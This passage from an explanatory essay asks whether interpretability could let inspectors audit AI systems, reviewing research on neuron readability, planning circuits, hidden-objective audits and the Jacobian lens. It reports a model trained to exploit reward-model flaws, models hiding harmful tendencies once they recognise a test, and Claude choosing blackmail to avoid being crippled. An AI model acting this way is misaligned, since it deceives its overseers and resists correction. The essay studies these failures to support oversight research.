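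He then applied this approach to language models. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of them. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he counts neuron "poles", because many neurons in modern models can take both positive and negative values, and each direction can have its own meaning. Mowshowitz quotes him as estimating that roughly 90% of the poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

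If neurons are the natural units, inspectors could go through every one and know how many they had left, because anyone with a copy of the network can count its neurons. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, by contrast. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, as a crossword does, because each neuron that people understand limits what the neighbouring ones could mean. He therefore thinks that mapping a whole network might be easier than searching it for something as vague as "deception", which probably has many smaller parts that researchers will not know about until they look.

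### What the new percentages measure

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they describe different models and use different standards, an objection Mowshowitz also makes. The first came from an early attempt to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons with automated tools. The second comes from Qwen3-32B and counts poles rather than neurons. A pole qualifies if it has one main function, even if it also has offshoots. The closest to a fair comparison is within GPT-2 XL, where the figure rose from 1.7% to about 70%, but there too the standard changed along with the tools. Separating the two effects would require applying one standard to the same neurons with both the old and new tools.

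The small sample is a lesser worry. With 500 random neurons, chance alone would usually move a result of 70% by no more than four percentage points. But the sample cannot support a claim about every neuron. Even if all 500 had been readable, by the rule of three up to 0.6% of the network, or about 1,800 neurons, could still be unreadable. The 70% result implies that roughly 92,000 neurons have no single main meaning.

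Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of language models preliminary. No outside group has formally reviewed it, and Goodfire, which was valued at $1.25 billion in February, has a commercial interest in the result. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and details are to follow in a companion paper. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026).

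It is unclear whether that companion has appeared. In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, with Cammarata among its authors. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) summarises the Goodfire paper as studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and giving short descriptions of neurons that predict when they will be strongly active. That is a harder test than checking whether a neuron has one main meaning. But the summary does not mention Kimi K3, a far larger model, so the claim about trillion-parameter models still depends on the essay.

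### How other researchers responded

An anonymous OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Evžen Wybitul observed that many people who work on interpretability, including Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders, were saying it was "fine". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, did not accept the essay's conclusions and replied with a parable. Mowshowitz interprets him as having become only slightly less pessimistic.

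Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave the most substantial reply. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The examples differ in how well they support the claim. "V shape" names a property that all the neuron's images share. "Iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" each resemble the next, but the last does not contain "iy". An inspector who labelled the neuron "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". If looser connections count as one meaning, more neurons have a single meaning, but knowing that meaning helps an inspector less in predicting what the neuron will respond to. This matters little to someone who wants a general picture of a network, but a great deal to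 someone who wants to rule something out, because the responses a label misses are still part of what the neuron does.

### Whether neurons are the natural units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computations can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. For example, they traced how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, and the circuit they built from neurons was as small and as accurate as one built from features. This removes one of the main reasons for building a dictionary of features, at least for the tasks they studied.

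de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, asked whether individual units mean anything at all. A model's activations can be rotated, which mixes all the units together while keeping the distances between activations the same. If the original units were arbitrary, a randomly rotated version would match other models just as well. The team took one small model and compared it with others, finding for each unit in one model the unit in the other that behaved most like it. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

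The original units also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than rotated ones did. However, a rotation chosen to give the best match did considerably better than either, so the original units carry some meaning but are not the best description of what the model represents. The team tested the units of each model's hidden representations, which are not necessarily the neurons Cammarata studied, so the result bears on his claim only indirectly.

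The missing curve detectors are a more direct problem. Examining individual neurons in InceptionV1, the network that contains the cat-and-car neuron, had not revealed them. The neuron view may be right about most of what this network represents but miss some of it.

### Readable parts in unread combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. He argues that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee that we have understood all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Inspectors who correctly interpreted each neuron on its own would miss the plan.

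GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. An AI model checking one pair a second would need about 1,500 years to check them all, but 10,000 copies working in parallel could finish in about 55 days. There are also about 4.8 quadrillion groups of three, which the same copies would need over 15,000 years to check at the same rate, and about 10³⁰ possible groups of six. Advanced models have millions of neurons.

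These numbers are too high an estimate of the difficulty if most combinations do nothing. Two neurons matter together only if a later neuron responds to the combination, and that neuron is in the catalogue too. If a network acted on pointed objects plus socks, there might be a neuron for that combination, and an inspector who read it would find the plan without checking any pairs. Cammarata's expectation that each reading constrains its neighbours depends on this sort of structure.

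Researchers can sometimes trace a computation from input to output and understand both what each neuron represents and how the neurons work together. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built as a test case for interpretability, with neurons that are easier to interpret than usual. In one circuit, early neurons respond to particular words, others represent that a character is hungry, and later ones raise the probability of "eat". When the researchers forced a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply.

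Many neurons can each push a network's output slightly in the same direction and together produce a behaviour, without any single neuron representing the network's conclusion. Inspectors then have to find the group, and examining its members separately may not help.

### Groups of neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers. They ran it on more than ten million prompts and estimated how much each neuron influenced its prediction of the next word. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together far more often than chance would explain. An algorithm then divided the linked neurons into groups, which the researchers call communities.

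The researchers tested each community on another ten million prompts. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, a standard quantity that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They counted a community as necessary if switching it off caused a change of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping it while switching off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers caused a change of at most 0.2.

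One community of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers where they occur, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the model's predictions by a median of 4.99. Keeping only those six, plus four neurons from a small set that is influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, changed them by 0.053.

A handful of neurons explains a behaviour that appears constantly, which is encouraging for people who want readable circuits. But it also means that an audit like Cammarata's can cover 98% of a network and still miss whole behaviours. If 2% of the neurons in those six layers were unread, that would be about 1,700 neurons, enough for more than 280 groups of this size.

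The six neurons also overlap in what they do. On prompts where the community was necessary and sufficient, removing any one of them barely changed the predictions, even though removing all six had a large effect. An inspector who switched off neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The researchers could test all 64 subsets of this community, but they allowed communities of up to 128 neurons, and 128 neurons have more than 10³⁸ subsets. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron badly disrupted the predictions.

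Overall, communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The 10.3% overstates how much of the model the researchers explained, because a prompt counted if a community accounted for the contribution of just one layer. When they required at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Most of what they found was also fairly simple. When they used an AI model to classify the communities, common phrases accounted for 31% of the prompts covered, and retrieval and computation for only 3%.

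Shilov and colleagues stress that these figures aren't an upper limit. Their method analyses only the last position in each prompt, so it misses neurons that work together across several words. It puts each neuron in only one group at a time, although a neuron may belong to several. It also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Better methods will probably explain more, and some behaviours may not depend on small groups of neurons at all.

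The method would probably miss neurons that work together only in very rare situations, such as a real opportunity to seize control of a power grid, and this limit would be harder to remove. Two neurons got a link only if they were among the most influential on at least five of the same prompts. Lowering that threshold would not solve the problem. About 150 neurons count as most influential on each prompt, which makes 11,175 pairs, so ten million prompts produce about 112 billion pairings. The 30 layers that the researchers searched contain only about 92 billion possible pairs. If influence were spread evenly, the average pair would appear together about 1.2 times by chance, so a threshold of one would link most pairs.

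## Whether goals and plans can be found inside a network

The second of the five claims is that inspectors can identify a system's goals and plans from a catalogue of its network. Researchers have read plans out of several networks, and some of that evidence is strong. They know much less about how to read goals.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. On their account, a system plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to guide its actions. A goal is the outcome that the evaluation favours. A system can change its plan often while keeping the same goal, so its plan at one moment gives only a hint of its goal.

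### What reading a goal requires

Finding the concept "blackout" in the power-grid system would not show that it intends to cause one, because it must represent blackouts to prevent them. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Astral Codex Ten, its researchers found features for security risks and unsafe code when the model was trying to gain extra permissions on its computer. When they suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive, because it had been using them in thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

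An inspector who claims to have read a system's goal should be able to show four things:

1. Inspectors can decode the goal from the activations.
2. Changing the representation of the goal changes the behaviour to match.
3. The reading predicts what the system does in situations that played no part in producing it.
4. No other goal is at work.

Suppose inspectors of the grid system decode the goal "match supply to demand". They change the activations to represent "keep a tenth of supply in reserve", and the system starts to build a reserve. That is good evidence that the representation causes the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. If the decoded goal also predicts what the system does in its first blackout, the inspectors can be more confident that their reading doesn't just happen to fit the cases they studied. The system could still have a second goal that affects its behaviour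 only when the operators try to switch it off. Experiments on representations the inspectors have found can therefore support every item on the list except the last, which concerns anything they have missed.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a convenient place to look for plans because people can recognize good ones. The strongest neural chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it.

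Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved but a weaker version failed. Often the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move is decisive. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents that later move when it chooses the sacrifice.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position and measure how much the output changed. In one of the later layers, doing this to the square where the later move would land lowered the network's confidence in the right move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no special role, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50%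 to about 37%.

They also found a part of the network that carries information back from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate one. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered confidence by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and takes several lines of play into account.

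On these puzzles, researchers could decode part of a plan and change the output by interfering with it. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were likely to need look-ahead and left out every puzzle the network got wrong. They also do not describe the procedure the network uses to look ahead.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the failures by working out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 45.6% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by nearly the same rules.

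The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could recover the later move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the same internal connection still lowered the chance of the right move. But the late layers shifted towards safe play and usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

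An inspector who had correctly read the plan in the middle layers would have predicted the wrong move in each of these positions. The same mistake could lead a safety inspector to raise a false alarm about a harmful plan that later layers suppress, or to approve a system with a harmless plan that something else overrides.

Nobody deliberately trained Leela to be this cautious. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles and found that it would have put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move. They think safe play suited most positions in training, and the habit carried over to rare positions where it was wrong.

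### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player must push every box onto a target in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the game works. The network runs through its layers three times before each move.

Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would leave it and in which direction. When they drew the predictions on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when they made the network wait five steps before acting, which suggests that it was improving its plan while it waited.

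They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, for either the player or a box, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered the activations to represent "never" along the short route and to represent the first step of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random changes of similar size. Each figure below is an average over 200 levels.

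| Layer altered | Player's path, plan altered | Player's path, random change | Box's path, plan altered | Box's path, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, so the raw success rates overstate how much came from the plan. The gap between the raw rates and the random ones is still wide almost everywhere, and is narrowest for boxes in the first layer.

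In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban network without using probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one activation per square of the board. They inspected every channel and concluded that 59 store the plan. One of these, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will later move down. Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the 59 still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

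The researchers also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. The network had trained only on boards of ten by ten squares, and the researchers reasoned that stronger route-extending weights would let it maintain longer routes. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the network solved a forty-by-forty level. This is better evidence than any of the other planning studies offers that an interpretation of a network applies to new situations.

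The researchers also found no preference for short routes in the activations that store the network's plan, although training had deducted 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect the box with the target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. An inspector who concluded that the network prefers the shortest path would have described most of its behaviour correctly but been wrong about the cause.

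Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a working example of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for an AI that learns to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. They were partly concerned that those goals could differ from the ones training rewarded, as they do in this network, though here the difference is harmless.

Even so, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and the channels outside the plan still affected how many levels the network solved. Nobody has ruled out other mechanisms, even in a network studied this closely. The researchers also knew that the network's task was to get boxes onto targets, so they knew what a plan for it would look like. Inspectors of a general-purpose system would not have a list of its possible aims to check.

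### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model produces one word at a time, and it was long unclear whether it prepares anything further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model's neurons out of 30 million more readable features, then graphed which features activated which others on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested its predictions by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

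Researchers gave a language model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features at the line break and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem, the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other position.

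Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the other half, the substitute may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. Taufeeque and colleagues add that each graph is valid only for its own prompt, while an account of the weights covers every input.

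Other researchers have looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. At the line break, probes could detect the coming rhyme in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when the researchers swapped activations to see whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three families plan. *What's the plan?* (2026), another comparison of language models, is more encouraging and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. It also points to indirect evidence of planning: when researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes out reasoning that justifies that answer, so the answer must already have been influencing the text.

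When a model plans a rhyme, the plan covers a single line. None of these experiments tested for a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then tested whether teams who didn't know the objective could discover what was wrong with the model.

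The objective concerned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the language model about mistakes that reward models make, such as giving high scores to answers with some irrelevant property. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general aim to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

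Four teams looked for the model's objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The game showed that people can sometimes uncover a goal they were not told about. It is weaker evidence that they can do so from a model's internals, because the teams with the weights also had the training data, which included material about the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. Separating the effect of the weights from that of the data would require a team with the weights but not the data.

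The test on mistakes that training had not rewarded is a strength, because it shows that this description of the goal predicts new behaviour. But the game could not test whether anyone can rule out further goals, because a team won by finding the one right answer. Inspectors of a real system would not know whether to expect one hidden objective, several or none.

### Turning activations into words

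Searching through features takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers have tried to get descriptions of a model's activations in ordinary language. One approach is an activation verbalizer, a second AI model that receives the activations and writes sentences about them. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers train the verbalizer by rewarding it for correct statements about things they can check, such as the text the first model is processing or instructions hidden from users. Ideally, it then produces reports like "the model is thinking about cats, and has decided it doesn't like them".

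A verbalizer's accuracy on checkable facts does not guarantee accuracy on a hidden goal, since nobody has a set of real hidden goals with known answers to train it on. If its training did not cover a certain kind of misbehaviour, it may produce a confident guess. The easiest model to use as a verbalizer is a copy of the one under study, and LatentQA, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues cover, fine-tunes the language model itself. But if the original is plotting against its users, a copy might be too, which makes its reports hard to trust on that question.

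A natural language autoencoder offers a different check, in which one part turns activations into text and another rebuilds the activations from the text alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must have captured much of the information in them. As with sparse autoencoders, though, the reconstruction error can be small even when the text leaves out something rare and important.

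*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced a method that needs no second model. Its researchers call it the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of rates of change.) It works as follows:

1. The researchers take the activations at one layer and one position in a text. They calculate how a tiny change in each number would change the activations in the model's last layer, both at that position and at every later one.
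2. They average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts. This gives a single table for the layer, J.
3. To read a new set of activations, h, they multiply it by J. They then put the result through the step that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for words.
4. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

The reading is softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where W is the model's table for scoring words, norm rescales Jh, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

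Suppose a layer had only two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "France" and subtracts 1 from the score for "cat". Raising the second by 1 adds 0.5 to both scores, on average. If the activations are 1 and 0.4, "France" scores 2.2 and "cat" scores −0.8 (ignoring the rescaling), so "France" ranks first.

The averaging matters because a single text can mislead. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British writer on the Napoleonic Wars, in whose text "enemy" makes "France" more likely to follow, although the two ideas have no general connection. After averaging, the list shows what the activations make the model more likely to say across many contexts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, along with words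 such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The researchers checked the readings mainly by intervening on the model's activations. When they asked the model what it was thinking about, its answers matched the words in the lens, and when they inserted a different concept into the activations, the model named that one instead. In the same series of experiments, replacing "France" changed the currency that the model named. When the researchers blocked all the representations that the lens can read, Claude could still converse normally and recall simple facts but lost its more demanding reasoning abilities, according to Anthropic. Several variants of the calculation gave similar results. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a writer outside the team reproduced a small example on an open model.

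The lens also revealed signs of aims planted in models. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please flawed reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. In other tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" indicated that a model had recognised an evaluation, and suppressing those representations sometimes brought out harmful tendencies that it had concealed. This is probably the most useful result so far for anyone worried about systems that behave well only during testing.

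But a list of words doesn't show what the model is trying to do. "Secretly" could appear because the model is hiding something, or because it has noticed that the code it is reading contains something hidden. The lens mostly finds concepts that fit into a single word-piece. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they turn into predictions of the next word. The lens can't read most of what a model represents. The model does its deliberate reasoning mainly in the part the lens can read, so that is a sensible place to look for a scheme, but a habit like Leela's caution might never show up there.

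Another of the team's experiments raises the contamination problem that worried Amodei. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Suppressing those representations largely undid the improvement, so they had helped cause it. Developers can therefore change what the lens shows by training what a model would say about itself. Training that rewards reassuring answers might produce reassuring readings, and the experiment does not guarantee that behaviour would always improve with them.

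### Planted goals and goals that nobody planted

Researchers plant goals in a network so that they can check an inspection's findings against a known answer. Otherwise, nobody could tell a team that missed a hidden objective from one that correctly found nothing.

A planted goal is probably easier to find than one that arises by itself. The researchers trained the model in the audit game on information about reward models and their flaws, which probably helped it form clear concepts of both and left evidence in the training data for the teams to find. That training may partly explain why words like "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens. A goal that developed gradually over millions of ordinary training tasks might not correspond to any familiar word, and no document would describe it. It could also depend on many small tendencies that each look harmless.

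Failure in such tests should therefore count for more than success. If a method cannot find a goal that researchers planted, it would be rash to rely on it to find one they did not. Finding a planted goal is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the method can work in an easy case and is much weaker evidence that a network has no dangerous goals.

Two game-playing networks provide examples that nobody planted. Leela's late layers favor safe moves even where its training procedure would have selected a winning sacrifice, and the Sokoban network does not favor shorter routes, although it lost points for every step in training. Discovering both from the networks' internals was a real achievement, but researchers could check what they found against the winning move in one case and the published scoring rule in the other. No comparable standard covers what a general-purpose assistant ought to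 do in every situation, so a small departure would be much harder to notice.

### Whether a large model has a definite goal

All of this assumes there is a goal to find. Taufeeque and colleagues found one in a Sokoban network, but say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally. A network can perform well without an internal goal. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which networks did arithmetic using rules of thumb instead of a general method, and Leela's play combines look-ahead with habits that sometimes override it.

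Language models' goals may be even less definite, because the same model can behave differently in different internal states. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic led Claude to believe that the company was about to cripple it. Claude also came across emails revealing that the employee responsible was having an affair. As the deadline approached, a pattern of activations that the researchers associate with desperation grew stronger, and Claude eventually chose blackmail. Artificially strengthening this pattern made blackmail more likely, while strengthening one for calm made Claude more likely to accept being crippled. "Avoid being weakened" would describe Claude's goal in some of these runs but not others, so an inspector who examined only calm runs might have missed it.

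The model also seems to keep some point of view of its own across conversations, though a point of view is much less specific than a goal. After the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the Jacobian lens shows the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model is still reading the user's message. When the model plays a different character, the lens shows the word "fictional".

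Goals and plans may be easier to find in more capable systems. In Bush and colleagues' network, plans became clearly decodable at the same stage of training when extra thinking time began to help. Ma and Rui found a clearer signal of the coming rhyme in larger models. If the pattern holds, systems trained to carry out long projects may develop plans, and perhaps goals, that are more distinct than those of today's chatbots. That would make them easier to decode, but systems with more definite goals are also the ones people worry about most.

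If a large model has no single goal, inspectors cannot show that the model is safe by finding one and checking that it is harmless. They would have to show that no mixture of the model's tendencies, in any state that a conversation or task could put it in, leads to a catastrophic course of action. That is nearly the same as predicting its behaviour on every input, which reading its goals was supposed to make unnecessary.

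## How to know that an interpretation is true and complete

Suppose the inspectors of the power-grid system find a circuit that seems to compute the system's goal of matching supply to demand. The third of the five claims is that interpretations like this one are correct. The inspectors might have misread the circuit, or they might have read it correctly but missed another part of the network that computes a second goal. Researchers test for both mistakes by altering the network and observing how its behavior changes.

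### Two ways to test an explanation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. They also propose which activations hold the subtotal. On the input 2, 3 and 4, the subtotal is 5 and the answer is 9. Researchers can replace those activations with the ones from another input, such as 6, 1 and 4, where the subtotal is 7. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 11.

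Researchers repeat such swaps many times and score how often the network's output matches the prediction (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). A high score shows that the network uses those activations the way it would use a subtotal. This is better evidence than a probe gives, because a probe shows only that the information is present. But the score covers only the part of the network that the explanation describes. Swapping can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which critics warned that altered activations may set off pathways that are dormant in ordinary use, so that the explanation misrepresents how the network works. The method's defenders replied that the explanation still let them predict and control the network.

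In the other test, researchers remove everything the explanation leaves out, run the remaining circuit on its own, and measure the fraction of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. They call this fraction the circuit error. An error of zero shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs. Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their six neurons for the word after "an".

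Removal comes closer to testing completeness, but it can miss machinery that stays inactive during the tests, which is where a safety inspector most needs help. If the grid system has a second goal that becomes active only in a blackout, and the inspectors test on ordinary days, they can remove the machinery for that goal without changing any answers, so the circuit error would be zero. Both tests depend on inputs the inspectors choose, so an explanation that passes is supported only for situations like the ones they tried. Looking inside the network doesn't by itself remove the sampling problem that makes behavioural evidence weak.

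### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests at least single out one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then combine the results.

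The team found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They counted an interpretation as any assignment of logic gates to a circuit's neurons that fitted all the activations. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 in total. The team then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. Both algorithms got perfect scores on the swapping test, in 159 different ways.

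As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks with more tasks allow fewer competing interpretations, though the effect faded after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

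These are toy networks, and a large language model might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments.

Rival explanations aren't always a problem. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, and all the explanations of the XOR network agree on its output for the inputs it was built for. The ones that matter to an inspector fit every test but predict different behavior later. The grid system's goal, for example, could be to keep supply equal to demand or to keep the operators' screen showing that they are equal. Inspectors could tell these goals apart by altering the screen and seeing whether the system protects the real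 balance or the display, but only if someone has thought of the second goal.

### Scores that untrained networks also earn

Researchers cannot run careful experiments on each of several million features, so they often grade the features' labels automatically. An AI model reads new texts with certain words marked and uses the label to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The label scores higher when these judgments are more accurate.

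Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned nothing, which they made by replacing the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and random versions and graded 100 features from each. For the largest model, the two versions' scores overlapped. As a check, the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell close to chance.

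A high average score does not show that a dictionary has captured what a network learned, because dictionaries for random networks, which have no goals or other learned abilities, can also score highly. The labels can still be accurate, since features from the random networks mostly responded to one particular word-piece, and a label can correctly name it. Heap and colleagues suspect that a random network preserves much of the structure present in text. In trained networks, features become less tied to single word-pieces in later layers, but the standard scores do not measure this difference.

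The gap between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. They recommend routinely running the same method on a random network for comparison. An inspector who reports that 95% of a system's features have good labels should therefore also report the figure for a copy with random weights.

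### Giving a reading a margin of error

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to make interpretations more like measurements. He studied how individual neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter code-writing model respond to parts of Python, such as the "for" that starts a loop. He argues that earlier interpretations depended on the researcher's choice of prompts and gave no margin of error.

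Wilam generates his prompts from a written list of everything that may vary, such as the names in the code, its length and the surrounding constructs, and samples each variation as often as it occurs in a large collection of public code. Some prompts contain a real loop, and others contain the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. He subtracts each neuron's average response to the second kind of prompt from its average response to the first, which leaves its response to the loop itself. He then divides this difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code. A result of 2 means that the neuron's average response to a real loop is two spreads higher than its response to the word alone.

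He then draws the whole set of prompts a second time. He uses the difference between the two sets of readings as the unit of noise, and counts a change as real only if it is clearly larger. Before anyone relies on the readings, he runs nine checks, two of which can stop the process. For example, if shuffling the labels on the prompts gives a reading as strong as the real one, nobody should interpret the real one. He also compares the trained network with one that has random weights, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

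The method also measures how much the answer depends on the choice of prompts. When Wilam changed the proportions of the surrounding features, the readings moved by a median of 2.34 noise units, so a reading made on one mixture of prompts may not hold for another. Wilam reports that Anani and colleagues (2026) provide a related guarantee for circuits by certifying components against resampling of the data.

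Guarantees of this sort protect against interpretations that arose by chance, but they do not show that an interpretation is correct, because a wrong one can also be stable. Each of the 45,500 interpretations of the XOR network, for example, would survive a new sample of the same inputs. The guarantees also apply only to the kind of input that the researcher sampled, and Wilam's prompts were short pieces of code with a median length of 55 word-pieces. He could collect as many examples of loops as he liked and know that each was a loop, but inspectors have no similar supply of known examples of harmful goals.

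### Why a deception detector is hard to check

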